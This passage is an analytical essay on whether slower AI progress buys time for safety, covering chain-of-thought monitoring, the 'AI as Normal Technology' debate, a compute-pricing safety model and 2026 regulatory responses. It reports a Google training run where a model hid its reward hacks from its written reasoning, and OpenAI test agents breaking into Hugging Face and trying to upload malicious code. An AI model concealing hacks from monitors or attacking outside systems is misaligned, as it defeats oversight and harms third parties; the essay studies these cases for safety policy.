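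*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from about 11.2 percent to about 36.4 percent.

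Hacking probably increased by about a quarter, though anyone reading only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the features in the solutions are a good measure of how often the model hacked, the number of hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

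This is close to what Wentworth predicted, since training removed the visible sign of a fault and left the fault. But the run was small and not part of any model Google released. Google's researchers also found the problem, because they could compare the reasoning with the solutions. The company cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Such a comparison can expose a shortcut that leaves traces in code, but a dishonest policy recommendation might leave none.

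Some faults seem to be getting rarer. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Less cheating in tests could mean that developers have fixed the behaviour or that models have become better at hiding it. Google's experience suggests that testers should inspect the work itself before deciding which explanation is right.

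Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models which predict text better can work out more without writing it down. Training by reward, or on text from other models, can also give models more control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they get more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening. More capable AI could therefore weaken one of the main tools for finding faults. A chip shortage that held back capability would preserve this tool for longer, but a robot shortage would not.

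Sometimes a problem stays hidden only until somebody invents the right test. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, including newer ones. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for such control didn't exist yet. The test let a group detect something it previously couldn't, and Wentworth's invented numbers don't account for that kind of improvement. But people were already using the model before the test existed.

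Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could reveal faults that do not appear in the model's behaviour or written reasoning. Mature interpretability tools could be the kind that Wentworth thinks would make extra time worth having, because researchers would no longer have to rely on what a model writes.

But researchers would also have to understand how a model's parts work together. A plan to deceive people would probably involve many parts, and researchers could know what each one does and still not recognise the plan, just as a buyer can know every word in a contract and still miss a harmful clause.

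## Whether companies and governments use the extra time

Once someone finds a fault in an AI system, the company still has to spend time and money fixing it, perhaps while a rival is releasing its next model. If the company won't, a government has to make it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that institutions will cope. They argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

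### Why AI might spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. The paper divides AI's development and adoption into three stages, each with its own speed limit. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products, and *diffusion* spreads those products as people and organisations change how they work.

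Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits to invention, such as researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas and the expensive computing that new methods need. They think the effects of AI would be slow even if new methods arrived arbitrarily fast.

Innovation slows when a product has to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better driving allowed more realistic trips, and those trips supplied better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI can't simply read it.

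New technology can take even longer to spread through the economy. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be following the same path. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

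Organisations are especially cautious where errors hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on techniques that were decades old. This caution makes sense. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which made the tool look accurate on old records but didn't help it identify sepsis in new patients.

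Slow diffusion gives regulators time to learn from small accidents. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains why Waymo did better.

These constraints limit the pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they decline to predict what comes after the world they describe.

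### What their confidence about catastrophe rests on

Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained that they aren't arguing that AI is safe because it is slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The economic argument relies on slow diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can control AI systems without aligning them, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider particularly hard.

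Even the leading defenders of slow diffusion don't conclude directly from delay that the risk is low. Their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again separates the two claims. Someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Whether misuse leads to disaster depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

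Narayanan and Kapoor address a chain of events in which more capable AI gains more power and people then lose control. Alignment researchers mostly try to make powerful systems harmless, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. Companies can give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage these controls, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying.

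They also expect people to trust a system with major jobs only after it has done well in minor ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would shut it down. A deceptive system might behave well in the minor jobs, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside their own systems and use other AI to catch lies.

All this is easier if AI never far outperforms people who use AI themselves, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

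They acknowledge several ways the argument could fail. Adoption might outpace regulators, or one company's AI might run nearly every consumer device and cause a disaster before the market punished the company. They also cite social media as a case where market forces didn't protect the public and regulators acted slowly, partly because researchers still can't agree on which harms the platforms caused. They leave out military AI.

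In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two other writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in catastrophe. In the statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that tests will often miss misalignment. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let it run critical systems, including data centres and technology companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within a decade developers deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best people can.

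Resilience requires government action, but the reply to Thompson calls the American government's resilience efforts underwhelming. According to the reply, there has been no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025), argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most careful. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that occasional use changes little, which is why they measure hours of use. That is a good measure of economic effect but a poor one of danger, because an official could get a disastrous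 policy from a chatbot in ten minutes, and an AI system with administrator access could do great harm in an afternoon.

The critics also doubt that learning from the real world has to be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because AI learns inefficiently from experience. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, the need for real-world experience would slow it much less. But a teenager starts with years of experience of the physical world, and a drug trial takes time however quickly the researcher learns.

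The critics' most important objection is that AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI and can put each new model to work at once. They expect this to produce an intelligence explosion, after which superintelligent systems would help remove the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome obstacles that lie outside the AI system. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic supports the critics' view that AI companies adopt their own products quickly, but it doesn't show how fast the rest of the economy will follow.

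The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the guide's statement that AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke into the company, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. But OpenAI had left out the automated review it uses in its products, the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The incident suggests that useful controls exist and that a leading company may not apply them until something goes wrong.

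In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to the year's incidents and look for a position between those of cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. They observe that the safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They also mention other cases, including one in which OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

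The critics accept that control works on systems of roughly human ability, but they expect it to fail later. They compare the problem to computer security, where a good password stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence service such as Israel's Mossad. Agencies that face such opponents also check that their own staff are loyal, which corresponds to alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor count on defenders having powerful AI too. That is a reasonable answer to misuse by people but a weaker one to misalignment, because the defenders' AI might be misaligned in the same way.

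The two sides also disagree about how to treat an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", unlike nuclear war, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. The critics point out that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, so the difference is one of degree. They add that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the prospect of a Covid-19 pandemic because the forecast relied on unproven assumptions. The critics are right that doubt about a risk is no reason to treat it as zero, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that, since they recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers whether or not the danger is real.

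### When dearer chips make developers safer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward safety, but scarcity changes the cost of safety. If chips become expensive, a company might spend less on safety, or it might develop more powerful systems more slowly and so have less danger to control. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) work out which is more likely.

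In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the race. Safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. For each developer,

performance = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing. The last exponent, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one.

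When the developers are identical, dearer computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*

The condition means the computing needed to keep a system safe grows faster than the computing needed to improve it. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the computing. Keeping the improved system as safe as the old one then takes 16 times the safety computing if *θ* is 2, but only twice as much if *θ* is 0.5.

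Suppose two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and the risks are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 64 percent. Suppose also that chips become so expensive that both developers halve their spending on performance and on safety.

| How much harder safety becomes with performance | Chance that each developer avoids a disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|
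| Before the price rise | 80% | 64% |
| After it, with *θ* = 2 | 85% | 72% |
| After it, with *θ* = 0.5 | 77% | 59% |

When *θ* is 2, the weaker systems are so much easier to control that half the safety spending is more than enough. When *θ* is 0.5, they are only a little easier to control, and the cut in safety spending matters more. In the full model, developers would also change how they split their computing, which would shrink both effects without reversing them.

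Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI. If the safety tax rises and later falls, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, a chip shortage would make developers safer while the tax was rising and less safe once it was falling. Jensen and colleagues checked their result by computing many cases but didn't prove it. The developers in their model choose only once, so it can't show what researchers would do with extra years.

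Shortages rarely affect every company equally. A company with long-term chip contracts in effect pays less than its rivals. In the model, an overwhelming advantage makes the outcome safer because the leader no longer has to race, but a small advantage can make it more dangerous because the companies behind may take fewer safety precautions to catch up.

Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Giving a discount to developers who pass a safety audit is probably much better, but a chip shortage provides no such discount. Suppose a company can afford 100 units of computing and spends 10 of them on safety, but auditors require a quarter of the total. Without a discount, complying would cut its performance computing from 90 units to 75. With a 20 percent discount for passing, the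 same money buys 125 units. The company can then use 31 for safety and 94 for performance, slightly more than the 90 it had for performance before.

### A slowdown that people choose

A shortage slows careful and careless developers alike, and it ends when supply recovers. A chosen slowdown could last until developers showed that their systems were safe. But it would require rivals to agree, inspectors to check compliance, and evidence of safety that a deceptive system can't fake, while a shortage needs no agreement and nobody can cheat on it.

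The AI Futures Project proposed such a slowdown in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others, would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would advance together. Larsen said development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Companies would publish everything except the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could check their work.

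The plan slows AI research much more than it slows industry. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan's scenario, in which the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. That growth is close to the rate Binder estimates for a fully automated economy. People would gain time to solve alignment, but most would lose the ability to strike well before superintelligence arrived. The plan tries to compensate by spreading power widely and keeping the changes reversible, and both would depend on politics.

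Kokotajlo argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. He told Axios it was worth recommending even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI progress and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The case for the plan doesn't depend on disaster being inevitable, because a substantial chance of it would be enough to justify some delay.

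Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical objection to restricting who can build advanced AI. Nuclear treaties are partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. They expect openly available models to catch up with the best ones within months, so governments would have to impose ever stricter controls. This is a serious problem for any permanent restriction, but less so for one that applies only to the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. A material constraint that can't stop AI by itself could therefore help inspectors enforce an agreement to slow it down, though it would help less as training became cheaper.

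Companies have since begun discussing limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to pretraining loss.

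Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more training by reward. Both better prediction and training by reward can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. A limit on perplexity might therefore protect this method of monitoring from better prediction while encouraging companies to weaken it through more training by reward.

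The exchange is encouraging because two leading rivals discussed a slowdown tied to safety evidence and shared data about it within a week. But they have not yet reached an agreement or decided what to measure, what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

### How governments responded to the agent incidents

OpenAI responded sooner than any government. It halted the training of its strongest models twice between July and late September, according to *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). By then, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to disclose more incidents but said that none was as severe as those already public. The pauses show that a company can stop training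 when it wants to, but not that it will wait to resume until it has fixed the problem.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive even if lawmakers do nothing, and it addresses harm that people can trace to one company. But it comes after the damage, and courts can take years to rule. A fine or settlement would also do little to deter a company that expected its next system to be worth trillions of dollars.

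The European Commission could move faster because it already had a law to use. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act came into force in August 2024, but these powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

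The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the act leaves out the dangers of testing, as does the view that AI is dangerous only once people deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. The July attack is a good reason to add security rules for testing.

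Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement might not have prevented an attack by agents still in testing.

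The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to covering that case, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for strong legislation, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature.

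Earlier government limits on AI models hindered a company's cyber defence, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. As a result, Hugging Face couldn't use those models to defend itself in July and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as lobbying against limits on open models, though the complaint behind it was real.

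### From warning to safeguard

The 2026 incidents were unusually good warnings. They had an identifiable victim, outside investigators published an account of the main one within six weeks, and people could see that something had gone wrong without accepting a theory about superintelligence. Within five months, the incidents had led to a lawsuit, official questions in Europe and several bills. So institutions did respond to AI risk before a catastrophe, contrary to what some critics say.

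But no government had yet required a new safeguard in response. The quickest official actions used existing laws, and the European example suggests that a new law can take two years to become enforceable. A gradual loss of influence, or a system that hid its preparations, would give governments less to react to, so they would probably respond less well than they did to these incidents.

It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will make developers more careful, whether the Commission will use its strongest powers, or what OpenAI changed during its pauses. A fall in reported incidents wouldn't answer these questions, because companies might be reporting a smaller share of them. Outside investigators would have to check the companies' records.

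The value of extra time depends on these lags. In November, the AI Futures Project concluded that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, after the forecast explosion. A chip shortage that delayed the explosion by two years would let the law take effect first. If Congress passed nothing, the same shortage would postpone the explosion to 2029, but no new federal safeguards would be in place.
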